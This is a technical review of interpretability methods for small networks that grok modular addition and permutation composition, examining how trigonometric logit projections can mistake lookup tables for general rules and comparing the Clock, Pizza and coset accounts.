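Suppose a circuit is a pure lookup table. It gives the correct label a logit of L on a fraction α of the p² pairs, and all its other logits are zero. Its logit vector has αp² entries equal to L, so its squared length is αp²L².

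By the closed form of the projection, only the average logit at each offset matters. The average is αL at offset 0 and zero at every other offset, and the overall mean is αL/p. The trigonometric logits are therefore

t(0) = αL(1 − 1/p), and t(d) = −αL/p for every other offset d.

Each offset occurs p² times in the long vector, so the squared length of the projection is

p² [t(0)² + (p−1) t(d)²] = α²p²L²(1 − 1/p).

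Dividing by the squared length of the table gives the share that lies in the trigonometric subspace:

α(1 − 1/p).

For p = 113 and a table listing 30% of the pairs (α = 0.3), 29.7% of the squared length of the table's logits lies in the trigonometric subspace, compared with 0.004% for a random vector. The share is large because each trigonometric vector has the same value on all pairs with the same offset. The projection therefore replaces the peaks of height L on the listed pairs with peaks of about αL on every pair.

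The table's share is divided equally among the 56 waves, at 2α/p each. Five key frequencies together contain 10α/p, or 2.7%.

The same calculation quantifies the assumption behind excluded loss, that memorisation is spread over the Fourier patterns. For a table of randomly chosen pairs, the 20 patterns at five key frequencies contain about 2.8% of the squared length. That is almost 18 times the share they would have if the spread were even, but removing them still leaves 97% of the squared length. The overlap therefore affects excluded loss with a few key frequencies much less than it affects the projection onto all 56 waves.

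However, the low figure for five frequencies depends on the table having a sharp peak at the correct label. Suppose instead that its logits are the sum of the five key cosines on the listed pairs and zero on all other pairs. The share is then exactly α for both projections, so choosing fewer frequencies doesn't help. A network might memorise roughly this way if it builds its answers from waves that are already growing. The perturbed Fourier solution that He and colleagues describe suggests that something similar can happen.

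### Perfect accuracy from a table

After projection, the table's logit is positive at offset 0 and negative everywhere else. The trigonometric logits depend only on the offset, so the correct label has the largest logit for every pair, including pairs that aren't in the table. Even a network that had memorised a single sum and output zeros for every other pair would be 100% accurate after projection.

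The projection in effect averages the logits at each offset from the correct label over all pairs, then gives every pair the same averages. The correct label wins if its average is even slightly higher than that of each wrong offset. Suppose the table also gives a logit of L to some wrong label on every unlisted pair, with these errors spread evenly over the wrong offsets. The projected logits still favour the correct label on every pair as long as α is above 1/p, which is chance accuracy.

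Perfect accuracy after projection therefore doesn't prove that a network generalises, and a low loss isn't reliable evidence either. With L = 20 and α = 0.3, a table that gives only zeros on unseen pairs has a loss of 4.73 on them, the same as random guessing. After projection onto all 56 waves, the correct label leads by αL = 6 on every pair, and the loss falls to about 0.25. Projecting onto five key frequencies also gives perfect accuracy, but the loss falls only to 4.21, so in that case the loss does show how weak the signal is.

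This affects one of Nanda and colleagues' supporting results. They measured accuracy while keeping only the five key frequencies in the logits, and concluded that the network learns to generalise, apart from some noise, before it removes that noise. Their filter gives each label its own coefficients, so the exact result for the cosines doesn't carry over. But a rough calculation suggests that a table of a random 30% of the pairs would also get most inputs right under this filter. Restricted loss, their main measure, is more demanding because the correct label must also have a large lead.

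### Which tables would pass the 95% check

Varma and colleagues selected generalising networks partly by checking that over 95% of the logit norm came from the trigonometric subspace. If the norm is the length of the vector, the subspace must account for a little over 90% of the squared length. A lookup table reaches that share when it covers about 91% of the inputs. If the 95% refers to squared length, the table must cover about 96%.

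Accuracy on held-out pairs rules out such a table. With p = 113, a table that covers 91% of the inputs leaves out more than 1,100 pairs, on which it would do no better than chance. The efficiency results also suggest that the selected networks weren't tables, since the weight they needed didn't grow with the size of the dataset.

### Tables that also answer swapped pairs

A memorising circuit that has seen only (a, b) may also answer (b, a). Varma and colleagues write that this doesn't matter for their analyses, but it affects the size of the overlap, because a table that answers both orders covers more pairs than it was trained on. With a random training fraction α, it covers about 1 − (1−α)² of all pairs. For α = 0.3 that is 51%, so the share of its squared length in the trigonometric subspace rises from 30% to 50%.

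He and colleagues trained a network on 75% of the pairs for p = 23. At the end of the memorisation stage, its test accuracy was about 70%, all of it from pairs whose mirror image was in the training set. The network failed completely on pairs it had seen in neither order.

An idealised table with the same coverage would include 93% of all pairs. It would have 89% of its squared length, or 94% of its length, in the trigonometric subspace, just short of the 95% threshold. After subtracting the average logit for each input, the share of its length would be 96%, so the table would pass. Held-out accuracy would also be misleading, since 70% looks like partial generalisation unless the researcher excludes mirror images from the test.

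Coverage also grew during memorisation. By about step 1,000, the network had learned the training pairs whose mirror images were also in the training set, but its accuracy on the other training pairs had dropped to zero. It learned those later. For an idealised table, this would raise the trigonometric share from about half to almost nine tenths, even if the network had learned no rule that works on truly unseen pairs. A rising share therefore doesn't by itself show that a generalising circuit is forming.

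### A network with both circuits

The overlap distorts the two logits that Varma and colleagues track. Suppose p = 113 and α = 0.3, the generalising circuit adds 10 to the correct label's logit on every pair, and the memorising circuit adds another 20 on the training pairs only. All other logits are zero.

The correct label's logit is then 30 on training pairs and 10 on unseen pairs, so its average is 0.3 × 30 + 0.7 × 10 = 16. The mean of all logits is 16/113, or 0.14, so the trigonometric logit is 15.9. Subtracting that from the correct label's logit gives 14.1 on training pairs and −5.9 on unseen pairs.

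| Contribution to the correct logit | Actual | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Generalising circuit, all pairs | 10 | 15.9 |
| Memorising circuit, training pairs | 20 | 14.1 |
| Memorising circuit, unseen pairs | 0 | −5.9 |

The memorising circuit is twice as strong as the generalising circuit on the training pairs, but the measure gives the generalising circuit the higher value. If the memorising circuit also answers swapped pairs, the measured values on the training pairs are 20 for the generalising circuit and 10 for the memorising one, the reverse of their true strengths.

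The memorising circuit contributes nothing to the logits on unseen pairs. The value there is negative because the projection assigns part of the circuit's output on the training pairs to every pair, and the residual cancels that part on the unseen pairs.

The correct logit alone doesn't determine the loss. Varma and colleagues assume in their simulation of grokking that memorisation leads to confident wrong answers on unseen inputs. Suppose the memorising circuit in the example also adds 20 to the logit of a wrong label on each unseen pair, with the errors spread evenly over the offsets. The correct logits are still 30 and 10, and the trigonometric logit only falls from 15.9 to 15.7. But the loss on unseen pairs rises from 0.005 to 10, because a wrong label's logit is now 10 higher than the correct one. Plots of the correct logit would look almost the same whether the network gets every unseen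 pair right or gets them all wrong.

### Negative memorisation on training pairs

Varma and colleagues suggest that the overlap probably made the memorisation logits negative on training pairs in their semi-grokking runs. But the definitions imply that the overlap alone can't make the average negative.

With T and U again as the average correct logits on training and unseen pairs, and m as the mean of all logits, the average residual logit on training pairs is

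(1−α)(T − U) + m.

In the idealised mixture, T − U is exactly L, the strength of the memorising circuit. The overlap multiplies L by 1−α, which shrinks it but can't change its sign. The mean m is slightly positive in that example, so it doesn't make the residual negative either. If the table also covers swapped pairs, the factor is about (1−α)², which is also positive.

The effect is also weakest in the semi-grokking runs, where the negative values appeared. Those runs used 12% to 16% of the pairs, so the overlap would remove only that fraction of the memorising logit, or 23% to 29% if the circuit gives the answer for both orders of a pair.

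A negative average requires either a sufficiently negative m or higher correct logits on unseen pairs than on training pairs. The first is easy to overlook because adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the softmax probabilities. Subtracting 20 from every logit in the original mixture leaves all probabilities, both losses and the trigonometric logit of 15.9 unchanged, but it lowers the residual on training pairs from 14.1 to −5.9. Subtracting 20 only on the training pairs lowers their residual by the same amount.

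Research on language models offers a possible reason for a network's mean logit to move. For each example, the loss gradient on the logits is the predicted probabilities minus a list with a 1 at the correct label and zeros elsewhere. Both sum to 1, so the gradient sums to zero over the labels, and plain gradient descent leaves the average of the output weights unchanged. Adam, a widely used training algorithm, divides each weight's update by a running estimate of its gradient's size, so the updates no longer cancel. *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (2025) identifies this as the cause of a collective shift in language models' output embeddings, the weight vectors that produce the logits.

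In *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026) connect the shift to logits that keep growing during long training. When they replaced Adam with gradient descent plus momentum for the output layer alone, the logits stayed nearly the same size.

Varma and colleagues trained with AdamW, which rescales updates in the same way, so their networks could have drifted too, but there are reasons to doubt it. In language models, the drift comes from large differences in how often words occur, whereas the labels in modular addition are almost equally common. Chen and colleagues also used no weight decay in their main experiments and note that weight decay delays the instability. The networks that grokked were trained with strong weight decay, which penalises a large shared component in the output weights. The mechanism also doesn't fix the direction of the drift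 in advance.

The other possibility is that unseen pairs had higher correct logits, even after subtracting each input's average. That would be odd in a network that still relies on memorised answers, though it could happen on individual training pairs whose logits are unusually low. The paper gives neither the mean logit nor the separate averages for these runs, so it doesn't show what made the values negative.

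### Centring the logits

The easiest fix is to subtract the average logit from each input's logits before measuring anything, as Chughtai and colleagues did for logit similarity. This sets m to zero and removes every shift that doesn't affect softmax. A negative average on training pairs would then mean that the correct label stands out less on those pairs than on unseen ones.

Researchers can also centre the output weights during training. *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (2026) subtracts the mean output embedding after every update, which makes the mean logit zero and leaves the probabilities, loss and gradients unchanged. Chen and colleagues note that this equivalence assumes exact arithmetic and no weight decay. For measuring a finished network, subtracting the average afterwards is simpler and can't affect training.

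Centring doesn't reduce the overlap. In the mixed example, the measured memorising logit on training pairs falls only from 14.1 to 13.9, and the trigonometric logit stays at 15.9. For a pure table, the share in the subspace becomes exactly α.

### Measuring margins

A measure based on how far the correct label's logit exceeds those of the wrong labels would be closer to what the loss depends on. Varma and colleagues note that the difference between the two logits is enough when there are only two labels, but they see no clear equivalent for many labels.

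The useful definitions of the margin aren't additive. If the margin is the correct logit minus the highest wrong one, the margins of the trigonometric and residual logits needn't add up to the network's margin, because the highest wrong label may be different for the trigonometric, residual and full logits. Subtracting the average wrong logit instead would make the margins add up, but the result is just the centred correct logit multiplied by p/(p−1), so it doesn't improve on the previous repair.

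One compromise is to find the highest wrong label in the full network's logits and measure both parts' margins against that label. In the example with confident wrong answers, the network's margin on an unseen pair is −10. The trigonometric part contributes +15.9 and the residual −25.9, while the circuits actually contribute +10 and −20. This shows that memorisation is overriding the general rule, which the correct logit alone does not show. However, the overlap still inflates both numbers, and the highest wrong label may change between training steps.

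### Fixing the key frequencies

In the simplest case, projecting onto the finished network's key frequencies removes most of the overlap. Suppose the generalising circuit in the mixed example produces five equal cosines that sum to 10 at the correct label. Projecting onto these five waves gives 10.5 instead of 15.9. The residual is 19.5 on training pairs and −0.5 on unseen pairs, close to the actual 20 and 0.

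Like excluded loss, restricting the projection to the key frequencies requires knowing which frequencies the network ends up using. Nanda and colleagues identified these from large Fourier coefficients in the matrix that maps neuron activations to logits. A run that never generalises may not have a clear set, and a semi-grokking run could still change its frequencies later. The restriction doesn't help for networks that use all frequencies.

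The repair also fails if the memorised answers use the same waves as the general rule. If the memorising circuit adds five equal cosines that reach 20 on the training pairs, the narrow projection gives a trigonometric logit of 16 again. The sharp-peaked table is therefore a favourable case, and a researcher would need independent evidence about the shape of the memorised logits.

### Calibrating on random or wrong labels

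One could also measure the overlap in networks that can only memorise, and correct for it. Varma and colleagues trained such networks on completely random labels for their efficiency experiment. But these labels are unrelated to a+b, so the logits at the memorised labels are spread over all offsets. A table of random labels has an expected share of about 0.004% in the trigonometric subspace, the same as a random vector. Calibrating with it would put the overlap near zero, while a table of correct answers has an overlap of 30%.

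Mixing correct and wrong labels is more useful because, on a training pair with a wrong label, a memorising circuit raises the logit of the assigned label while a generalising circuit raises that of a+b. A researcher can compare the two logits directly, without projection. *To grok or not to grok* (2023) used corrupted labels to study modular arithmetic in two-layer networks. Large enough networks memorised the wrong labels and still answered unseen pairs almost perfectly. The study identified the neurons responsible for memorisation by how weakly their weights concentrate on a few frequencies. Pruning these neurons led to perfect accuracy on the uncorrupted data.

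Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, trained two-layer networks on half of the pairs for p = 113, with up to 80% of the training labels replaced by wrong ones. For each neuron, they found the strongest frequency in its output weights and kept only that frequency in its input and output weights. Even with 80% wrong labels, the filtered network reached near-perfect test accuracy. A second network, built from what the filter removed, mostly reproduced the wrong training labels and did poorly on the test pairs.

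Projecting the logits couldn't have established this, because a pure lookup table would also reach perfect accuracy after projection. With 80% wrong labels on half of the pairs, the table is right on 10% of all pairs, while each wrong offset accounts for only about 0.36%. Liu and Lu instead filtered the weights and kept the phases that the network had learned. They also found that the phases in the two sets of input weights added up to roughly the phase in the output weights, which the trigonometric algorithm requires but a lookup table does not.

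Their method has its own drawbacks. The filtered network and the remainder don't add up to the original, because the neurons respond nonlinearly to their inputs. The method also requires knowing that frequencies are the right thing to filter. Selecting whole neurons with a score that doesn't depend on the task improved test accuracy much less than the frequency filter did. Applying the filter to the selected neurons helped further, but didn't match filtering the full network. They concluded that the general rule is spread across many neurons and mixed with memorisation, which is also a reason to doubt that the two circuits' logits simply add in such networks.

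Wrong labels also change the training problem. Weight decay can remove memorised correct answers because a general rule can replace them, but no rule can replace arbitrary wrong answers. In some settings with weight decay, the networks in *To grok or not to grok* predicted the true labels of the corrupted examples instead of memorising the wrong ones. Liu and Lu found that networks fitted wrong labels faster than correct ones at the start of training. The strength of memorisation may therefore differ between the wrong and correct labels in the same training set, and the residual logits are supposed to measure it on the correct ones.

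## 2023 to 2026: different algorithms with overlapping logits

A general rule whose logits only partly fit the sum of cosines can make the projection as misleading as memorised answers can. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports such a rule for modular addition.

Zhong and colleagues trained one-layer transformers with p = 59 and compared two versions. One has ordinary attention, like the transformer of Nanda and colleagues, and can use it to multiply. The other has constant attention, so it adds the two embeddings and passes the sum to a layer of neurons. Both versions learn to add perfectly. Zhong and colleagues concluded that the first uses the trigonometric algorithm, which they call the Clock, and that the second uses a different one, the Pizza.

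### Two ways to add on a circle

Both algorithms first place a and b on a circle, at the angles ω_k a and ω_k b. The Clock then adds the angles by multiplication, which gives label c the score cos(ω_k(a+b−c)).

The Pizza takes the midpoint of the two points instead, which requires no multiplication. The midpoint is

cos(πk(a−b)/p) · (cos(πk(a+b)/p), sin(πk(a+b)/p)).

The bracket is a point at half the angle of the sum, and the factor in front gives the distance from the centre, with a negative value putting the midpoint on the opposite side. All pairs with the same sum therefore have their midpoints on one line through the centre. On a clock face, the midpoints for 2+3 and 1+4 both lie in the direction halfway between 2 and 3. 10+7 also makes 5 o'clock, and its midpoint is on the same line but in the opposite direction, halfway between 8 and 9. The lines for the different sums cut the disc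 into slices, hence the name.

The network still has to double the angle, and it can do so approximately with absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. Neurons that pass on positive inputs and replace negative ones with zero (ReLU neurons) produce absolute values easily, since one neuron can handle x and another −x. Applied to the midpoint's two coordinates, this gives roughly |cos(πk(a−b)/p)| cos(ω_k(a+b)). The same operation with the axes turned by 45 degrees gives the matching sine. A weighted sum then produces the Pizza's logits:

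|cos(πk(a−b)/p)| cos(ω_k(a+b−c)).

This is the Clock's score multiplied by a factor that depends on the difference between the inputs. The approximation is close, because cos 2t accounts for 99.1% of the squared length of |cos t| − |sin t|. Trained networks use more complicated combinations of absolute values, but the formula fits them about equally well. When Zhong and colleagues reduced the embedding of the constant-attention network to a single circle, the Pizza formula explained 99.2% to 99.3% of the variance of its logits, while the Clock formula explained about 75%.

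The Pizza algorithm is less accurate on pairs on opposite sides of the circle. Their midpoint is close to the centre, so all labels get scores near zero. With one circle, the constant-attention network answered 32.8% of the pairs correctly. With the first six principal components of its embedding, which make three circles, it answered 91.4% correctly, because pairs that are opposite on one circle usually aren't opposite on another. The network with ordinary attention reached 100% with six components.

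### What the projection keeps of a Pizza network

The share of the Pizza's logits in the trigonometric subspace follows from the earlier result that the projection averages over all entries with the same offset. For a fixed offset d, the inputs a and b still take all p² combinations, so the extra factor is replaced by its mean. The mean of |cos x| over a full range of angles is 2/π, or 0.637. The projection is therefore 0.637 cos(ω_k d), and since the cosine vector has squared length p³/2, the projection's squared length is

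(2/π)² · p³/2.

For the squared length of the Pizza's logits themselves, take one pair at a time. The squares of cos(ω_k(a+b−c)) add up to p/2 over the labels, and the mean of cos² x is 1/2. With p² pairs, the total is p³/4. Dividing the first by the second gives

8/π² ≈ 0.81.

The value 2/π is exact only for continuous angles, but for p = 31 or more, the discrete angles change the share by less than 0.001. The number of frequencies doesn't affect the share either, because for any given pair, waves of different frequencies are perpendicular over the labels. The share is therefore 81% for each frequency and for their sum.

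A perfect Pizza network has 81% of the squared norm of its logits in the trigonometric subspace. If the residual counts as memorisation, the other 19% would be memorised answers. An idealised lookup table that covers 82% of the pairs has the same share in the subspace. The network would also fail the check that Varma and colleagues used to select generalising networks, which required 95% of the logit norm to be in the subspace, because it has only 90% there.

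The other measure, which uses only the correct label's logit, works better. The residual logit of the correct label is |cos(πk(a−b)/p)| − 0.637, which ranges from 0.363 when a = b to almost −0.637 for opposite points. It averages zero over the whole table and close to zero over a random training set. The network therefore appears to have memorised nothing on average, although single pairs can look memorised.

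Most of the 19% has a familiar form. The factor |cos x| equals 2/π plus waves in 2x, 4x and so on, and the wave in 2x is by far the largest. Multiplied by cos(ω_k(a+b−c)), it becomes

0.21 [cos(ω_k(2a−c)) + cos(ω_k(2b−c))],

which peaks at the labels 2a and 2b. These are the same by-products that appear in the idealised network whose neurons square their input. In that network, the factor is cos² x instead of |cos x|, and the same calculation gives the two thirds found earlier.

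| Factor that multiplies the cosine | Where it occurs | Share in the trigonometric subspace |
|---|---|---|
| constant | Clock | 100% |
| absolute value of cos(πk(a−b)/p) | Pizza | 81% |
| square of cos(πk(a−b)/p) | idealised network with squaring neurons | 67% |

A useful component can even be missing from the subspace altogether. In the embedding of the constant-attention network, Zhong and colleagues found three further circles, which they call accompanying pizzas. Each produces logits close to

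−cos(ω_k(a−b)) cos(ω_k(a+b−c)).

This is largest for pairs opposite each other on the main circle, where the pizza is weakest. But cos(ω_k(a−b)) averages zero over the table, so the projection removes all of it. Even so, adding an accompanying pizza at 0.42 times the main one's strength would raise the trigonometric share from 81% to 99%, because it cancels the by-products at 2a and 2b. In the trained network, these circles had little effect on the final predictions, and alone they gave only 16.7% accuracy.

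### Distance irrelevance

To tell the two algorithms apart automatically, Zhong and colleagues measured how much the correct label's logit depends on a−b. They group the pairs by their difference, compute the standard deviation of the correct logits within each group, and average these p values. Dividing by the standard deviation over all pairs gives the distance irrelevance:

q = (mean standard deviation at a fixed difference) / (overall standard deviation).

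The distance irrelevance, q, is 0 if the difference completely determines the correct logit and close to 1 if the difference has no influence. It was 0.17 for the network with constant attention and 0.85 for the one with ordinary attention. Zhong and colleagues describe values up to 0.4 as typical of the Pizza and higher ones as typical of the Clock, but they used 0.6 as the dividing line when they mapped which settings lead to which algorithm.

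The measure is better at detecting a Pizza than at confirming a Clock. In an ideal Clock, all correct logits are equal, so both standard deviations are zero and q is undefined. The second network's q of 0.85 therefore describes variation that the Clock algorithm doesn't predict. When Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in this network, they were surprised to find that the correct logits varied with a+b, so some of the variation may come from the sum. The difference can account for at most 1 − q² of the variance, which is 97% for the first network and 28% for the second, so the supposed Clock network may also depend partly on the difference.

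A second measure, gradient symmetricity, requires access to the embeddings. It compares how a logit responds to small changes in the embedding of a and the embedding of b. The logit responds equally to both if the network adds the embeddings, but generally not if it multiplies them. The average similarity of the two responses was 99.4% for the Pizza network and 33.4% for the Clock network.

Many networks fit neither description well. When Zhong and colleagues varied the strength of attention continuously, the networks moved from Pizza to Clock, and some in between may use one algorithm on some circles and the other on the rest. Among transformers with perfect validation accuracy, only 34% of those with one layer, and between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers, had embeddings close enough to clean waves to count as circular. Nobody has shown that either formula describes the logits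 of the others.

### Low shares in networks that generalise

In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager and colleagues fitted the full set of logits to check whether networks trained with different learning rules compute the same thing. Their networks had two hidden layers and trained on 60% of the pairs for p = 31. The waves in a+b−c explained 57% of the logit variance under the standard rule, backpropagation with the Adam optimiser. They explained 42% when every neuron in the first hidden layer received an equally large learning signal, and 90% under deep feedback control, in which a controller pushes the outputs towards their targets during training.

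All these networks generalise. Test accuracy was 99.8% under the standard rule, 97.6% with equalised signals, and nearly perfect under feedback control. In ten further groups of networks, trained with eight other optimisers and two specially constructed rules, the explained share ranged from 42% to 68% and mean test accuracy was at least 97.5%.

If the unexplained part were memorisation, more than half of the equalised networks' output would be memorised answers. The share of variance in the trigonometric subspace also doesn't rank networks sensibly. A pure lookup table of the training pairs would have a share of about 59%, because memorised correct answers overlap with the subspace. That is slightly more than the standard networks have and much more than the equalised ones, although the table contains no information about unseen pairs.

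The share is probably high under feedback control because of the training target. The controller reduces the squared distance between the logits and a list with 1 for the correct label and 0 for all others. Logits that matched this target exactly would depend only on the offset, so the waves would explain all of their variance. The other networks minimise cross-entropy, which is low whenever the correct label's logit is well above the rest, so the wrong labels' logits can vary from pair to pair without affecting any answer.

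Sager and colleagues don't identify what the unexplained part contains. They report that the residuals of separately initialised standard networks have a correlation of 0.235, and see little evidence that these networks share a second computation. The low correlation is weak evidence against a shared computation, because two Pizza networks with different frequencies would have uncorrelated residuals. The modest correlation they found could come from common by-products, or from memorised answers if the networks trained on the same pairs.

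### Ruling out the Pizza

A good fit to the cosines would not have ruled out the Pizza algorithm. The trigonometric waves explained 81% of the variance in artificial Pizza logits, and the Pizza's waves explained 81% of the variance in artificial Clock logits. Both figures are the 8/π² derived above, because the angle between two vectors is the same whichever one is projected onto the other.

Two other statistics do separate the algorithms. Adding the Pizza's waves to the trigonometric ones raised the explained variance by at most 0.0012 in the networks trained with the three main rules, compared with 0.19 for artificial Pizza logits. These networks had a distance irrelevance between 0.976 and 0.990, so the difference between the inputs explains at most 5% of the variance in their correct logits.

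These results exclude the Pizza formula but don't establish the Clock. For p = 31, replacing the correct logits with independent random numbers would also give a distance irrelevance of about 0.976. The networks also receive their two inputs side by side instead of added together. Zhong and colleagues had found very high distance irrelevance in a simple network with this design, so the absence of the Pizza may be due to the architecture rather than to something the learning rules share.

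### A check that every fitted network passes

Sager and colleagues also fitted the trigonometric waves to the logits on the training pairs alone and used the resulting function to classify the held-out pairs. It classified all of them correctly, for both the standard and the equalised networks. When the fit uses all the frequencies, this result follows from perfect training accuracy, so it is not strong evidence for a general rule.

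To prove this, let f(d) be the average logit at offset d over the training pairs. Each training pair has every offset exactly once, so the waves remain perpendicular when restricted to these pairs, and the closed form of the projection still applies. With m as the mean training logit, the fitted function is

t(d) = (f(d) + f(−d))/2 − m.

If the network answers every training pair correctly, the logit at offset 0 is the largest on each of them. Averaging preserves this, so f(0) is larger than f(d) for every other offset. It follows that

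t(0) = f(0) − m > (f(d) + f(−d))/2 − m = t(d).

The fitted function depends only on the offset, so it gives the correct label the highest score on all pairs, including the held-out ones. If the fit also includes sine waves, t(d) is f(d) − m and the same argument holds.

The calculation doesn't use the network's logits on held-out pairs, so a network that had only memorised its training data would also pass. The size of the fitted function's margin over the closest wrong label adds little evidence, because it must be at least as large as the network's average margin on the training pairs. That average was 5.0 to 5.2 in comparable runs, and the fitted function's margin was 6.1 to 6.8.

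Checks that could have failed also support the conclusion that these networks share a Fourier-based computation. In one, Sager and colleagues kept or removed selected frequencies in the input weights and measured the network's own test accuracy. The standard networks had 97% accuracy with only the eight strongest frequencies, compared with 58% with only eight random ones. Accuracy was 6% after removing the eight strongest and 44% after removing eight random ones. The equalised networks showed the same pattern less sharply. In another check, logits correlated about as well between networks trained with different rules as between networks trained with the same rule.

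The frequency test shows that the networks depend on a few waves in their inputs. A network using the Pizza algorithm would also pass this test, because it starts from the same circles, so only the two statistics above are evidence against that algorithm.

### Cosets behind the characters

For permutations, different mechanisms can produce exactly the same projection. Chughtai and colleagues found that the logits of networks trained on S5 correlate with characters, and inferred that the networks multiply matrices. Stander and colleagues trained the same kind of network and instead found neurons that sort permutations into cosets. A coset is the set formed by combining every element of a subgroup with one fixed element, such as all permutations that move object 5 to place 1.

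One neuron can help test whether a combined permutation belongs to this set. Suppose b is applied first and moves object 5 to place i, and a then moves the object in place j to place 1. The combination moves object 5 to place 1 exactly when i = j. In an example from Stander and colleagues, the neuron receives 6 − 2j from a and 2i − 6 from b, which add up to 2(i − j). It is active only if i is greater than j, and a partner neuron with the opposite signs covers the reverse case. If either is active, the combination isn't in the set, and the output weights lower the scores of all labels in the set.

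There are 25 such sets, one for each pair of object and place. If all 25 tests work perfectly and count equally, the score of label c is, up to a constant, the number of objects that c and ab put in the same place. This equals the number of objects that abc⁻¹ leaves in place, which is the standard character of abc⁻¹ plus 1. After subtracting the average logit, the logits match the character exactly, so the projection onto characters would explain 100% of them even though the network never multiplies two matrices. Stander and colleagues prove a more general link between shared cosets and characters.

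They supported their account with experiments on 128 networks trained on S5. For almost every neuron, they found a subgroup whose cosets explain some of the variation in its activity, and usually nearly all. When they removed the neurons that didn't fit, accuracy stayed the same in 126 networks and fell to 99% and 98% in the other two. Reversing the sign of the input from either a or b alone reduced accuracy to zero, while reversing both left it at 100%. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value, which lets one neuron compute what otherwise takes a pair, lowered the average loss from 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³. They argue that the matrix multiplication account doesn't predict this improvement.

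Wu and colleagues later questioned how much such interventions prove. They repeated them on a network that they knew could not work by cosets and got results in the same direction. Their explanation combines both accounts. In the standard representation of S5, every permutation rearranges five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. A neuron's weights come from the positions of such vectors along a fixed direction. Its inputs are therefore both entries of a representation, as Chughtai and colleagues found, and constant on cosets, as Stander and colleagues found.

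Unlike the two earlier accounts, this one explains why networks learn the standard representation much more often than another four-dimensional representation, even though their matrices are the same size. The standard representation's smallest suitable set has five vectors, so a complete circuit requires 25 neurons, one for each ordered pair of vectors. The other representation's smallest set has ten vectors, so a complete circuit requires 100 neurons.

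To test the explanations, Wu and colleagues used each one to calculate a guaranteed minimum accuracy without running the network on every input. A description that misses important parts of the mechanism should give a poor guarantee. The coset account gave no guarantee for any of the 100 networks trained on S5. The combined account guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of them, in about a third of the time needed to test every input. It gave no guarantee for about half of the networks, many of which turned out to deviate from the description. The coset account's failure is weaker evidence, because the calculation may have been too pessimistic.

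*Sequential Group Composition* (2026) treats Wu and colleagues as having unified the two earlier accounts, but they call their work a step towards unification. They claim to understand only about half of their networks, though all the networks showed both properties.

### Are Clock and Pizza one algorithm?

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea of cosets to modular addition and argues that the Clock and the Pizza are versions of one algorithm. It models that algorithm on the Chinese remainder theorem, by which two remainders can identify a number. For example, if a number from 0 to 90 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Each remainder narrows the answer to a coset, and only 10 is in both cosets.

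A prime modulus has no such smaller remainders, but waves can play a similar role. For a given frequency, one can reorder the numbers so that the wave completes a single cycle. A ReLU neuron with this frequency is then active on a run of neighbouring numbers, which McCracken and colleagues call an approximate coset. Each frequency narrows the answer to such runs, and the frequencies together single out the correct label. McCracken and colleagues prove that the correct label can get a good lead over the wrong ones with a number of frequencies proportional to the logarithm of the modulus. The number of frequencies in their trained networks also grew logarithmically with the modulus, with both ordinary and constant attention.

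Their neuron-level evidence is that nearly all first-layer neurons in every architecture they tested, including the supposed Clock networks, receive the sum of one wave in a and one wave in b at the same frequency. They allow that quite different circuits can carry out the same abstract algorithm, so Clock and Pizza could still be separate implementations.

In a follow-up, *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) argue that the two architectures also represent their inputs in the same way. They downloaded a Clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published and found that the inputs to its neurons at one frequency form a disc, as in the Pizza. The neurons were most active when a and b were close together, so the logits should also depend on the difference between them. This fits the distance irrelevance of 0.85, which allows some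 dependence.

They then trained 703 networks of each architecture for p = 59. Values of distance irrelevance and gradient symmetricity overlapped substantially between ordinary and constant attention, so neither measure could always distinguish the two architectures. But the networks with ordinary attention varied widely, and some of their first-layer neurons also contained a wave in a+b, which requires multiplication. *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition*, by Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, describes both architectures as having Pizza-like neurons in the first layer and Clock-like waves in later layers and the logits. The evidence supports a continuous range better than two separate types, but it doesn't show that all these networks are the same.

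The matter isn't settled in the literature either. *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (Memana, 2026) still describes the Clock and the Pizza as qualitatively different mechanisms. It also shows that training a single neuron on modular addition doesn't always lead to a single frequency, so training doesn't necessarily produce the simple waves that McCracken and colleagues observed.

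The trigonometric share can vary even among networks built from the same kind of neuron, so whether one counts one algorithm or two makes little difference to the projection. The share depends on how the phases of the input waves are distributed. In the network that He and colleagues studied, each neuron has the same phase for both inputs and twice that phase for its output. With squaring neurons of this kind, the by-products at 2a and 2b add up, and the trigonometric share is 67%. If the two input phases vary independently and the output phase is their sum, the by-products cancel in a large enough network and the share is 100%. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found widely spread phases in networks that receive a and b side by side, and closely aligned phases in networks that add the two embeddings first.

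## 2024 to 2026: tasks without a known formula or a complete input table

Addition modulo a prime suits the projection unusually well because researchers can write down the algorithm's logits and run the network on every input. Later work has tried the method, or a similar one, on tasks where researchers can't do one or both of these things. The first unexpected result came from subtraction, although it seems very similar to addition.

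### Subtraction

In theory, the formula for addition also works for subtraction. Replacing b with −b turns subtraction into addition, so the expected waves are cos(ω_k(a−b−c)), and the algebra of the projection stays the same. Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*, tested this on one-layer transformers that had learned addition or subtraction modulo 97 from 30% of the pairs. They split the logits into waves at the key frequencies, waves at all other frequencies, and a residual, then computed the loss from different combinations of these parts.

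| Parts of the logits kept | Loss, addition | Loss, subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| everything | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| key frequencies (restricted loss) | 5.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.71 |
| key and other frequencies | 5.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.56 |
| key frequencies and residual | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 5.3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| other frequencies | 4.58 | 7.74 |
| residual | 5.39 | 21.8 |
| other frequencies and residual | 5.38 | 21.9 |

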